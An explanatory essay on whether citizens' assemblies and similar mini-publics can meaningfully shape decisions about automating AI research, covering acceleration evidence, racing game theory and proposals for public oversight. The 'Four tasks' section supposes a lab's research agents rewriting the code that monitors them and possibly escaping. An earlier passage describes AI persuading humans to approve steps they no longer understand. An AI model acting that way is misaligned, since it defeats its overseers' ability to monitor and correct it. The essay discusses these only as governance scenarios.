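# Can citizen deliberation meaningfully inform decisions about automating AI research?

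## What automated AI research is and how citizen deliberation works

In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and interpret the research that produces better AI systems. Organisers of a citizen deliberation choose ordinary people by lot, give them time, information and access to experts, and ask for their considered advice on a policy question. The frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are handing a growing share of their research to the models themselves. How far and how fast they go will affect many people who have no part in the decision. For this reason, some theorists and campaigners, including the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, want randomly chosen citizens to have a say in it.

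The question became practical in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Less than eight weeks later an outside evaluator estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported both events for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and noted that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Anthropic had already written in *When AI builds itself*, a company essay with data up to May 2026, that "people outside AI companies should be involved in this deliberation". It proposed bringing together policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, but did not mention citizens chosen by lot.

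### Three degrees of automation

Building a frontier model takes engineering (writing code, keeping the computers running, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). AI can take over this work to very different degrees, so organisers would learn little of use by asking a panel of citizens whether they approve of "automation" without specifying the degree.

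The lowest degree of automation is AI assistance, in which people do the research and use AI for parts of it. In 2023, for example, they used chatbots to write short snippets of code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that labs have worked like this for years, with each generation of models writing some of the code for the next.

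In directed automation, AI does most of the work while people choose the problems and judge the results. In an April 2026 example, Anthropic set a group of agents (programs that let a language model, here its model Claude, act over many steps) to work on the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

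In the most automated case, an AI system sets the research direction and builds its successor unaided, while people are left to check what it does, if they can. This is what most people mean by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would bring about an "intelligence explosion". An AI that speeds up one training run has helped only once, but the gains can compound if the improved model then does the next round of improvement.

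A small version of the loop already runs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the code of a research agent, gives each rewritten agent the same budget and research tasks, and scores the results on data the agent never saw. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best version so far, and it then edits that version. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The underlying language models stayed the same throughout, so only the code around them improved. In the main run, a fixed agent built by humans proposed all the rewrites. When the team gave that job to one of the improved agents, it kept finding improvements, but the team could not show that it did the job any better.

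The labs do not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Fortune notes that some use the term for any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process. Recursive self-improvement has therefore been going on for years by the loose definition but has not begun by the strict one. Anthropic uses the strict definition and says "We are not there yet".

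The line between directed and unaided automation is also blurry. In October 2026, Conitzer took part in a working group formed to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the group soon found it had to decide what would count as recursive self-improvement. One unclear case is an AI that does everything except supply the hardware and approve each step, which humans do. Conitzer worries that people may keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that they are safe, much as a judge may defer to an opaque program that labels a defendant high-risk. A lab could then truthfully describe its research as human-directed even though the direction had become a formality.

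### How far automation has gone

Two figures from Anthropic get the most attention, and they measure different things. The first is the share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote, which rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. This figure counts lines that went into production, and Anthropic thinks it is an underestimate because its tracking has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. It gives little indication of who decided what the code was for. More code also doesn't mean proportionally faster progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

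The other figure is the share of research work that AI systems complete. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 GovAI paper, reports that AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The 26% refers to work in which Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision, which is directed automation in the terms used above. Labs presumably start with the tasks that are easiest to hand over, so the figure does not mean that AI is a quarter of the way to building its successor unaided.

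The work left to people is mostly judgement, and the evidence on how well AI can do it is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path and asked various models what they would have done next. A model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a harder test from November, in which METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations. This is a fair sample of what METR's own researchers do, and its staff found none of the results useful.

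The closest outside look at whether all this makes AI progress faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. They concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. On a composite index of benchmarks, the growth rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of the old progress in one. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate drops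 to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but stresses that this is a guess.

Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers move faster.

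Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Yet AI was writing over 75% of the lab's production code at the time. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports his remark and adds that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

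These statements can probably be reconciled. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug the next models, which is the loose definition. And a lab can automate a great deal of its work without moving much faster overall, for a reason that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

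1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose, for illustration, that writing code takes up 30% of the time a lab needs to produce a model, and that AI makes coding ten times faster. The whole process would then be only about 1.4 times faster, and even instant coding would not make it 1.5 times faster. Anthropic has seen this effect in its own work, where human review of code has become a new bottleneck. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to acceleration. That share is similar at the two labs, but they report different speedups.

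Nobody knows whether the trend will continue. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports no consensus among experts on whether progress will speed up or level off. It adds that people who disagree start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the matter, and an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Existing measurements are also limited. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect what happens inside companies or reveal whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety work. Briefings for a citizens' panel on this subject will therefore have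 to cover the disagreement among experts.

### Who decides now

For now, the labs decide most of this themselves. They choose which research tasks to delegate, how closely people should watch, what to tell outsiders, and when to take extra precautions, though laws in California and the European Union, among others, require the largest developers to disclose how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents. Governments may have to decide whether to adopt options that GovAI lists for policymakers, such as posting auditors inside the companies, setting safety requirements for continued development, limiting how fast capabilities grow, or building the means to shut down a dangerous experiment. If several labs or countries ever agreed to pause, someone would have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates, which are questions Anthropic leaves open. Few of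 these decisions are purely technical. Setting a speed limit on capabilities, for example, depends on a forecast of the danger and on how much risk people will accept for how much benefit, and for whom.

### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a group of ordinary people, chosen to mirror a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. Formats vary, but most follow the same steps. Suppose, for example, that a parliament wants advice on whether labs should need permission before they let AI systems run research without close supervision.

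The process begins with a convener, who commissions the exercise, pays for it or sets the question. Here the convener is the parliament, but it could be a ministry, a charity or a lab. The convener normally hires a specialist organisation to run the meetings and appoints an advisory group, with experts and interested parties from different sides, to check the programme for balance. It should also say at this point what it will do with the result.

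Then someone has to write the question. "Under what conditions should labs automate research?" assumes that they should, while "Should labs automate research?" lets participants answer no, though their answer may be little more than a slogan. Any wording involves some framing, which is the choice of question, options, witnesses and words that makes some answers easier to reach than others.

The next step is sortition, or selection by lot, usually in two stages. The organisers send invitations to several thousand randomly chosen addresses, and often fewer than one in ten people reply. A computer then draws a panel from the volunteers to match the population on age, sex, region, education and similar traits, and sometimes on attitudes to the topic as well. Organisers commonly pay members and cover travel and childcare, so that the panel is not limited to people with plenty of free time, such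 as retirees. Matching cannot correct for unlisted traits that make people more likely to accept the invitation.

The members then learn about the topic from briefing material, which the advisory group has usually vetted, and from witnesses. For automated AI research, the witnesses might include a lab's head of research, an evaluator, a critic of the labs, an economist and someone whose job is at risk. Members question the witnesses and, in some formats, choose some of them. Within a weekend, a layperson who had never heard of Amdahl's law may be asking questions about it. The quality of the members' judgement depends heavily on who spoke and what the briefing left out.

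Participants talk mostly at small tables, each with a trained facilitator whose job is to draw out quiet members, restrain talkative ones and stay out of the debate itself. The organisers reshuffle the tables from time to time so that no group becomes a faction. Participants pass ideas back and forth between the tables and the full meeting.

After that, members write the recommendations themselves or correct a text that staff have compiled from their notes. Disagreements hidden by vague wording tend to emerge at this stage, because someone has to decide what a phrase like "close supervision" means. Most larger bodies then vote on each item, often by secret ballot and sometimes with a threshold above a simple majority. Smaller panels tend to look for wording that everyone can accept and record any remaining dissent.

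Finally, the report goes to the convener. In the better-run cases, the convener has promised to reply publicly within a set time, accepting or rejecting each recommendation and giving reasons. Mini-publics almost never have binding power. What decision-makers do with the recommendations is called uptake.

The four common formats differ in how much weight they give to each step.

| Format | Members | Length | Output |
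|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | about 10 to 25 | two preparatory weekends, then three or four days, largely in public | a joint written report on a technology |
| Citizens' jury | about 12 to 25 | two to five days | a reasoned answer to a set question |
| Citizens' assembly | usually 50 to 200 | several weekends over some months | recommendations, with the votes for each |
| Deliberative poll | from about a hundred to several hundred | usually one weekend | survey results before and after, with no joint report |

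Larger panels are more likely to include minority views. If one person in ten holds a view, the chance that a simple random draw of 15 people includes nobody who holds it is 0.9 to the power of 15, or about 21%. For a panel of 100, the chance is roughly one in 38,000. A consensus conference or a jury can therefore miss a sizeable minority by chance, so the case for listening to it has to rest on the quality of its reasoning. An assembly is more likely to resemble the public, but it takes months of work and costs a lot of money. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, has the best statistics, because each member answers the same questions privately at the start and at the end and the organisers can measure how opinion moved. But a minister can learn from the results only how much support for a speed limit rose, and has to work out from the transcripts, if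 there are any, what would satisfy the people who changed their minds.

### When a deliberation "meaningfully informs" a decision

A mini-public can go well at every step and have no effect on anything. It can also have its recommendations adopted in full because they were what the convener wanted all along. Participants' satisfaction and the number of recommendations adopted are the easiest things to count, and neither separates these cases from success. A deliberation meaningfully informs a decision if it passes four tests:

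1. The body answered a question that was still open.
2. The answer was the members' own informed judgement.
3. The answer reached someone with the power to act on it, in time.
4. It changed the decision, or the reasons given for it.

A question put to a citizens' assembly may not be open, because the convener has already decided or because the interesting options were never on the agenda. With automated AI research, the question can also be settled before the assembly finishes. An assembly may easily take a year from commissioning to report, and the share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

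Panel members need to understand the issue well enough to judge it, which organisers can partly check by asking knowledge questions before and after deliberation. The judgement also has to be the members' own, which is harder to establish. A useful test is whether a second panel, given the same question but different and equally competent witnesses, would have reached the same conclusion. Organisers seldom run a second panel, so the evidence that the judgement is the members' own is usually indirect.

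Citizens' recommendations are particularly difficult to put into practice here because the obvious recipient is a government, while companies currently make most of the decisions. A parliament can receive excellent advice on how quickly a lab should delegate its research to AI and have no legal means of acting on it. The lab could follow the advice immediately but is not obliged to.

The test of effect is the strictest, and the one on which the evidence is most often weak. It requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A high rate of adoption does not provide that comparison, because governments readily accept recommendations that match their existing plans. Better evidence would be that the decision-maker dropped a stated position after the report, or that a law contains a clause found in no earlier draft. The test counts changed reasons as well as changed decisions, which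 some will find too generous. But a government that rejects a recommendation and has to explain why publicly has taken the advice into account, unlike one that files the report without responding. To count, the explanation must address the citizens' argument, not just thank them for their time.

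## The case for letting citizens set the pace

People who want the public to have a say in AI usually start from fairness. In an October episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), Hélène Landemore discussed why elected officials, technical experts and companies should not be the only ones to decide AI's purpose and limits. The same argument could apply to interest rates, which few people want a citizens' assembly to set. But Landemore and Audrey Tang also make a more specific argument about pace. They think an assembly could help labs and governments out of a trap they cannot escape alone.

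### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang set out the argument in September 2026, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They begin with the days after Dario Amodei's call for slower progress. Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and matched Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown. But Landemore and Tang argue that the race goes on even if the chief executives agree, because the labs' race with each other is part of a larger race between the United States and China. American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules on the race between labs, so ending the race with China would remove their best excuse.

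Many people describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The usual remedy is an authority strong enough to punish anyone who races. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt, a game named after Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only for fear that someone else will. Here the stag is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is the temporary lead that one lab or country gets by racing.

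If that game is the right model, slowing AI down doesn't require a world government. The parties need assurance that the others are holding back, which takes verification and a witness they all trust. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of the verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival lab has little reason to trust their reports, and a rival government has even less. As a remedy, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

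### When assurance is enough

The argument depends heavily on the payoffs. The numbers below are invented, but they show how. Each entry is what one party gets.

| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

A party that believes its rival will slow with probability *p* expects a payoff of 4*p* from slowing and 3 from racing, so it slows only if *p* is above 75%. Two parties that both want a shared slowdown can therefore still race if each is only 70% sure the other will slow. A witness who raised their confidence to 80% would lead both to slow without punishing anyone. Persuading them that racing is more dangerous would also help. If a shared slowdown were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 30%.

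Coordination is harder with more players. In Rousseau's parable, one deserter is enough to lose the stag. If a lab has five rivals and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is 59%. Each would have to be about 94% reliable for that chance to reach 75%. An assurance mechanism that works for Washington and Beijing may therefore fail for half a dozen labs.

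Suppose that racing while the rival slows has a payoff of 5, because the winner gains something lasting. Racing is then better whether the rival slows (5 against 4) or races (3 against 0), which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance no longer helps, because a party that is certain its rival has stopped still does better by racing. President Trump seems to see the payoffs this way. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

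Verification could still be useful in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side slows down but returns to racing permanently once it catches the other cheating. A cheat gets 5 a month until discovery and 3 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 4 for honesty. If both sides value each month at 90% of the one before, cheating is the better choice only if it stays hidden for seven months or more. But this assumes that the cheat's lead never becomes decisive. If a few months of automated research were enough to win outright, the threat to resume racing would not deter cheating.

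Conitzer works out which game two parties face when each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. In his model, whoever starts it gains 1, and each process does expected damage *r* to both parties. The result depends on whether the risks add up. If they do, two processes do expected damage of 2*r*. If instead such processes either always end in disaster or never do, two are no more dangerous than one, and the damage stays at *r*. His formulas give the following games.

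| Damage *r* | Risks add up | Risks do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and both are better off | Both start, and both are better off |
| 3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both start, and both are better off |
| 3/2 | Neither starts, whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

So the stag hunt arises only when the risk is large and mostly shared. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two columns. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the stag hunt appears when *r* is between 1 and 2, and above 2 nobody has a reason to start. His model also leaves out any extra prize for being the only one to go ahead. With an extra prize of 1, the stag hunt at *r* = 3/2 turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

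Conitzer prefers a different story for the bottom right-hand game. Two tenants who like candles share a house that may be made of extremely flammable material. If it is, one tenant's candles are enough to burn it down, so a tenant whose neighbour lights candles may as well light some too. But not lighting them is the natural choice, and the only good reason Conitzer can think of for both tenants to light candles is that they got used to it when candles were small. This helps Landemore and Tang's case, because if the labs race largely out of habit, a prominent public body that named a stopping point might be enough to change what everyone expects.

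Whether the world is in a stag hunt therefore depends on what the parties believe about the danger and the prize. The chief executives' statements fit a stag hunt, but Trump's does not. Tang's own writing is not entirely consistent on this. Eight days before the joint essay, Tang (2026) warned in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* that whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, which is true in both games. But Tang's remedy there was shared rules like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. Tang credits the treaty's fixed end date with making investors force managers to switch refrigerants. Such an end date changes the payoffs as well as building trust. It is probably the safer prescription, since it would work in either game.

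### Who would believe an assembly?

An assembly cannot inspect a training run, so technical evaluators would still have to check the labs. The assembly could approve the evaluators' standard, question them in public and announce whether a lab had kept to it. This would fill the gap that Landemore and Tang point to, because the labs would no longer be judging themselves against their own thresholds.

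*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that proposes sortition for overseeing advanced AI, argues that random selection shields a body from capture. Neither a lab nor a ministry can appoint the members, or lobby them before the draw. But some members would go home to countries where they could not safely contradict the government. Independence from the US and Chinese governments also qualifies the assembly as a witness, but those governments might not believe it. A panel of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. It is hard to imagine the US government staking its lead in AI on the word of such a panel, or the Chinese government trusting one whose organisers it had not approved.

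Citizens monitoring a slowdown would also have to keep doing so for as long as it lasts. *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects to the attention that scholars of AI and democracy give to mini-publics, which meet for a limited period. It recommends studying the enduring publics that shape how people act together. The objection is serious for a slowdown that might last years. A standing assembly with rotating members would partly address it, though each new group would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

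Tang wants the pace an assembly sets to vary with the type of AI. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records a Japanese television interview in which Tang compared AI tools to means of transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, safe and useful tools such as translation should keep accelerating, and the computing power meant for the least understood systems should go to areas known to be safe. This is more attractive than slowing everything, but someone has to decide which systems belong in which category. Automated research is difficult to classify because a system that can improve a translation model can probably improve other models.

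### Plans for a worldwide deliberation

Landemore, Sorota and Tang proposed a global assembly on AI in June 2023, before the current alarm, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. The United Nations would commission the assembly, which would agree on the boundaries of AI and a universal bill of rights. Local assemblies would write policies for their own countries. The online climate assembly of 2021 had already set a precedent.

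By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time for this. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she proposed working in three tiers so that there would be at least some results if time ran out.

The first tier is a mass consultation through the chatbots people already use. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, more than any government can reach at once. The models would ask what people want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, they would turn the answers into a short draft, broken out by region so that averages did not hide disagreement. In the second tier, participants would deliberate with one another online, helped by AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft. The third tier consists of local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums.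 These would feed into a global assembly, with the UN as its natural convener, that could ratify, amend or supersede the earlier texts.

Landemore concedes that chatbot users may not be representative of humanity and that the models summarising their views have biases of their own. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected them instead of discarding them. That is a fair answer if there is time to make corrections. But AI may develop quickly, and the flawed original process could still be in use when the important decisions are made.

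The plan is also mostly about what AI is for, and it addresses pace only indirectly. People might say, for example, that AI should never build its successor without human approval, which would limit automated research. Landemore compares the resulting text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce and which signatories violate daily, but which governments and campaigners still invoke. She adds that states and companies that refused to take part would damage their reputations and could also be shut out of joint safety research and favourable arrangements for chips and computing.

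If exclusion lowered a lone racer's payoff from 5 to below 4, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt again. But the United States, which has more control over the supply of advanced chips than any other country, is one of the two main racers and is unlikely to cut off its own supply.

Others have different aims for a global assembly. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) see it as a counterweight to national rivalry that could also educate millions of people. The nonprofit One Project, in *How to Make AI*, wants assemblies to have the authority to set binding goals and constraints.

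The most organised effort, Citizens' Track on AI, asks for much less. It is a campaign to build deliberation into international AI governance, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Its white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* by Tim Davies and colleagues, asks leaders to create "docking points", where international bodies would hear and engage with evidence from public deliberations. The main target is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states attended its first session in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The campaign hopes that hundreds of community assemblies will contribute to the Dialogue. But at the end of July its interim secretariat, Connected by Data (2026), had no dedicated budget for the next steps, and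 in September it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies.

### Can a diverse group judge better than experts?

Landemore has long argued, partly on psychological grounds, that including more people also improves decisions. In *Human Nature and the Open Society*, Scott-Phillips (2023) draws on work by Landemore and the psychologist Hugo Mercier to argue that human reasoning is suited to exchange with others. He cites many experiments in which discussion and diverse perspectives improved group decisions.

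The other part is mathematical and relies on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, in which a random group of problem solvers outperforms a group made up of the best individual solvers. The best solvers tend to think alike and so get stuck in the same places, while someone in the random group can usually see a way forward.

A simple example shows the appeal and the weakness of averaging lay estimates. Suppose that AI will be able to train its own successor in 10 months. Three experts from the same lab guess 13, 14 and 15 months, for an average of 14. Three lay people guess 2, 9 and 16. Two of them are further off than any expert, but their average is 9, only one month off. Now suppose that all three lay people have read the same misleading article, which adds six months to each guess. Their guesses become 8, 15 and 22, and their average of 15 is worse than the experts'.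 The lay guesses are as spread out as before, but averaging only cancels errors in opposite directions, so the six-month error they share remains.

The main objection to Landemore's argument is that its conditions may not hold here. Hong and Page assume that every solver has some competence at the problem, and that at least one member of the group can improve on any answer short of the best. Ordinary people know things about local transport that officials don't, but most would start out knowing very little about automated AI research and learn nearly all of it from the same briefing, so they could easily make the same errors.

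The comparison is also a little unfair to experts, because an expert panel need not be three people from one lab. A panel with an economist, a security specialist and a critic of the labs would have both diversity and knowledge, and the theorem would support using it too. The argument is probably strongest for spotting consequences that specialists overlook, such as what a sudden change would do to a particular town or trade. When the question is how much risk to accept, there is no correct number for people's errors to average out to, so the case for citizens rests on fairness instead.

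### What would count as public buy-in?

Many people with no connection to sortition have endorsed a role for the public. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day.

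This would give the public a different power from the one Landemore and Tang have in mind. Development would stop by default, and citizens could only refuse or consent to a restart. They would not need to judge safety themselves, because the scientists would also have to agree to the restart. This task would be easier for lay people than setting a pace.

But the statement includes no way of measuring buy-in, and the institute's own poll shows why that is a problem. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, since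 someone can reject unregulated development, or have no opinion, without opposing a race.

Later polls have the same weakness. Hendrix found that between 55% and 77% of adults in five American polls from 2026 thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and each poll worded the question differently. Whoever worded a buy-in poll would have some control over the result. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling gives only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals.

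It is unclear even what people would be consenting to. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The text accompanying the statement, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the first definition well before the second. Some people will also refuse consent whatever the evidence. Transformer reports in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. Unless some of them changed their minds, support could not rise above 70%, so a three-quarters threshold would mean a permanent ban.

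A citizens' assembly could settle on a definition and ask what safeguards people would want in return for their consent, but it would be a poor way to measure that consent. If 60% of a 150-member assembly voted in favour, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, even if the members were a perfect random sample. Members would also have spent weekends studying a subject that everyone else knew only from the news, so their approval would not mean that the public approved. It would be more defensible for an assembly to draft the terms and for a referendum to accept or reject them, which is close to Landemore's third tier. A national referendum would still leave out people in other countries, who would also be affected by superintelligence.

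## The case for a limited role: setting values beforehand and reviewing conduct afterwards

Some supporters of citizens' assemblies want citizens to say in advance which risks are acceptable and to judge afterwards whether companies and officials kept within those limits. Experts and officials would handle everything in between, so an assembly would not control the pace of AI. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can say what is possible but that public deliberation is needed to decide what is desirable. The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a similar division for politics in general. Citizens would define a society's aims and legislators would devise the means, because citizens could not judge the means without becoming experts in economics, sociology and political science (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017).

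Part of this view's appeal is that, according to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), AI technologists are setting the limits on AI risk themselves, whereas elected representatives, regulators and experts largely settled how much risk Americans would accept from earlier safety-critical systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk thresholds with a safety margin, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make a whole model unacceptable. That question doesn't look especially technical, so a panel of citizens could reasonably have a view on it.

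### Four tasks

In an August 2026 forum essay, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue separates four tasks that people often lump together as "AI governance". The differences between them would become clear if a lab's research agents rewrote the code that monitors them and nobody knew why.

Long before the incident, an assembly could have stated what society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally good at this. The question is about collective purposes and isn't urgent, so an assembly's slowness is an advantage. Xiyue's example is the French climate convention, which weighed social justice and fair burdens while working out how to meet an emissions target.

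Specialists should diagnose the incident. An assembly would take too long, and its members would lack the knowledge to read the agents' logs. Sharing those logs with them could also spread details that help someone do harm. Xiyue adds, however, that citizens can understand the basics of such an incident.

It is harder to decide who should choose the emergency response, because officials have to act quickly but should not have unlimited power. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set limits on emergency action in advance. For example, it might decide that officials can halt a training run for two weeks on their own authority but need a court's approval for a longer halt.

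After the emergency, citizens would review whether the institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue considers this a natural task for an assembly because it means comparing conduct with shared norms, including any that an earlier assembly set.

The scheme's weak point is that its tasks depend on one another. If officials halted the run for three weeks because they believed the agents were about to escape, the reviewers could not judge whether the halt was excessive without deciding how credible the danger was. For that they would have to rely on experts, who might be the people under review.

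Setting bounds in advance also requires someone to foresee what will go wrong, and specialists doubt that this can be done. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that effective red lines could be drawn for it. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. An assembly would face the same choice between vague bounds, which officials can interpret as they like, and precise ones, which may not cover the emergency that happens.

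### Citizens as a check on the powerful

In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg gives a different reason for having citizens review conduct afterwards. Bagg argues that randomly chosen citizens are better at checking powerful people than at making policy, because a lottery prevents three kinds of capture. Nobody can influence who is chosen, as they can with appointments and elections. The citizens have no career in the field to protect, whereas an official who reviews an AI lab this year may hope to work there next year. They also don't share the political class's blind spots. But a lottery ignores good reasons for choosing someone, such as expertise, as well as bad ones, so Bagg recommends it only where excluding the bad ones matters more.

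He thinks the same citizens would do badly as legislators. Laws compete for the same money and affect one another, so members would need years of training before they could judge them independently. Whoever designed the training would gain enormous influence, and after several years the members would have factions and careers of their own. Shorter terms would make them more dependent on the staff.

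Bagg proposes "citizen oversight juries". Each jury would sit for days or at most weeks, with compulsory attendance, to answer a yes-or-no question. For example, jurors might decide whether a regulator favoured a lab at the public's expense when it let the lab run research agents unsupervised. A law would define the public interest at stake and the standard of proof, and each side would have an advocate. The jury could overturn the decision or send it to judges, experts or legislators for further review.

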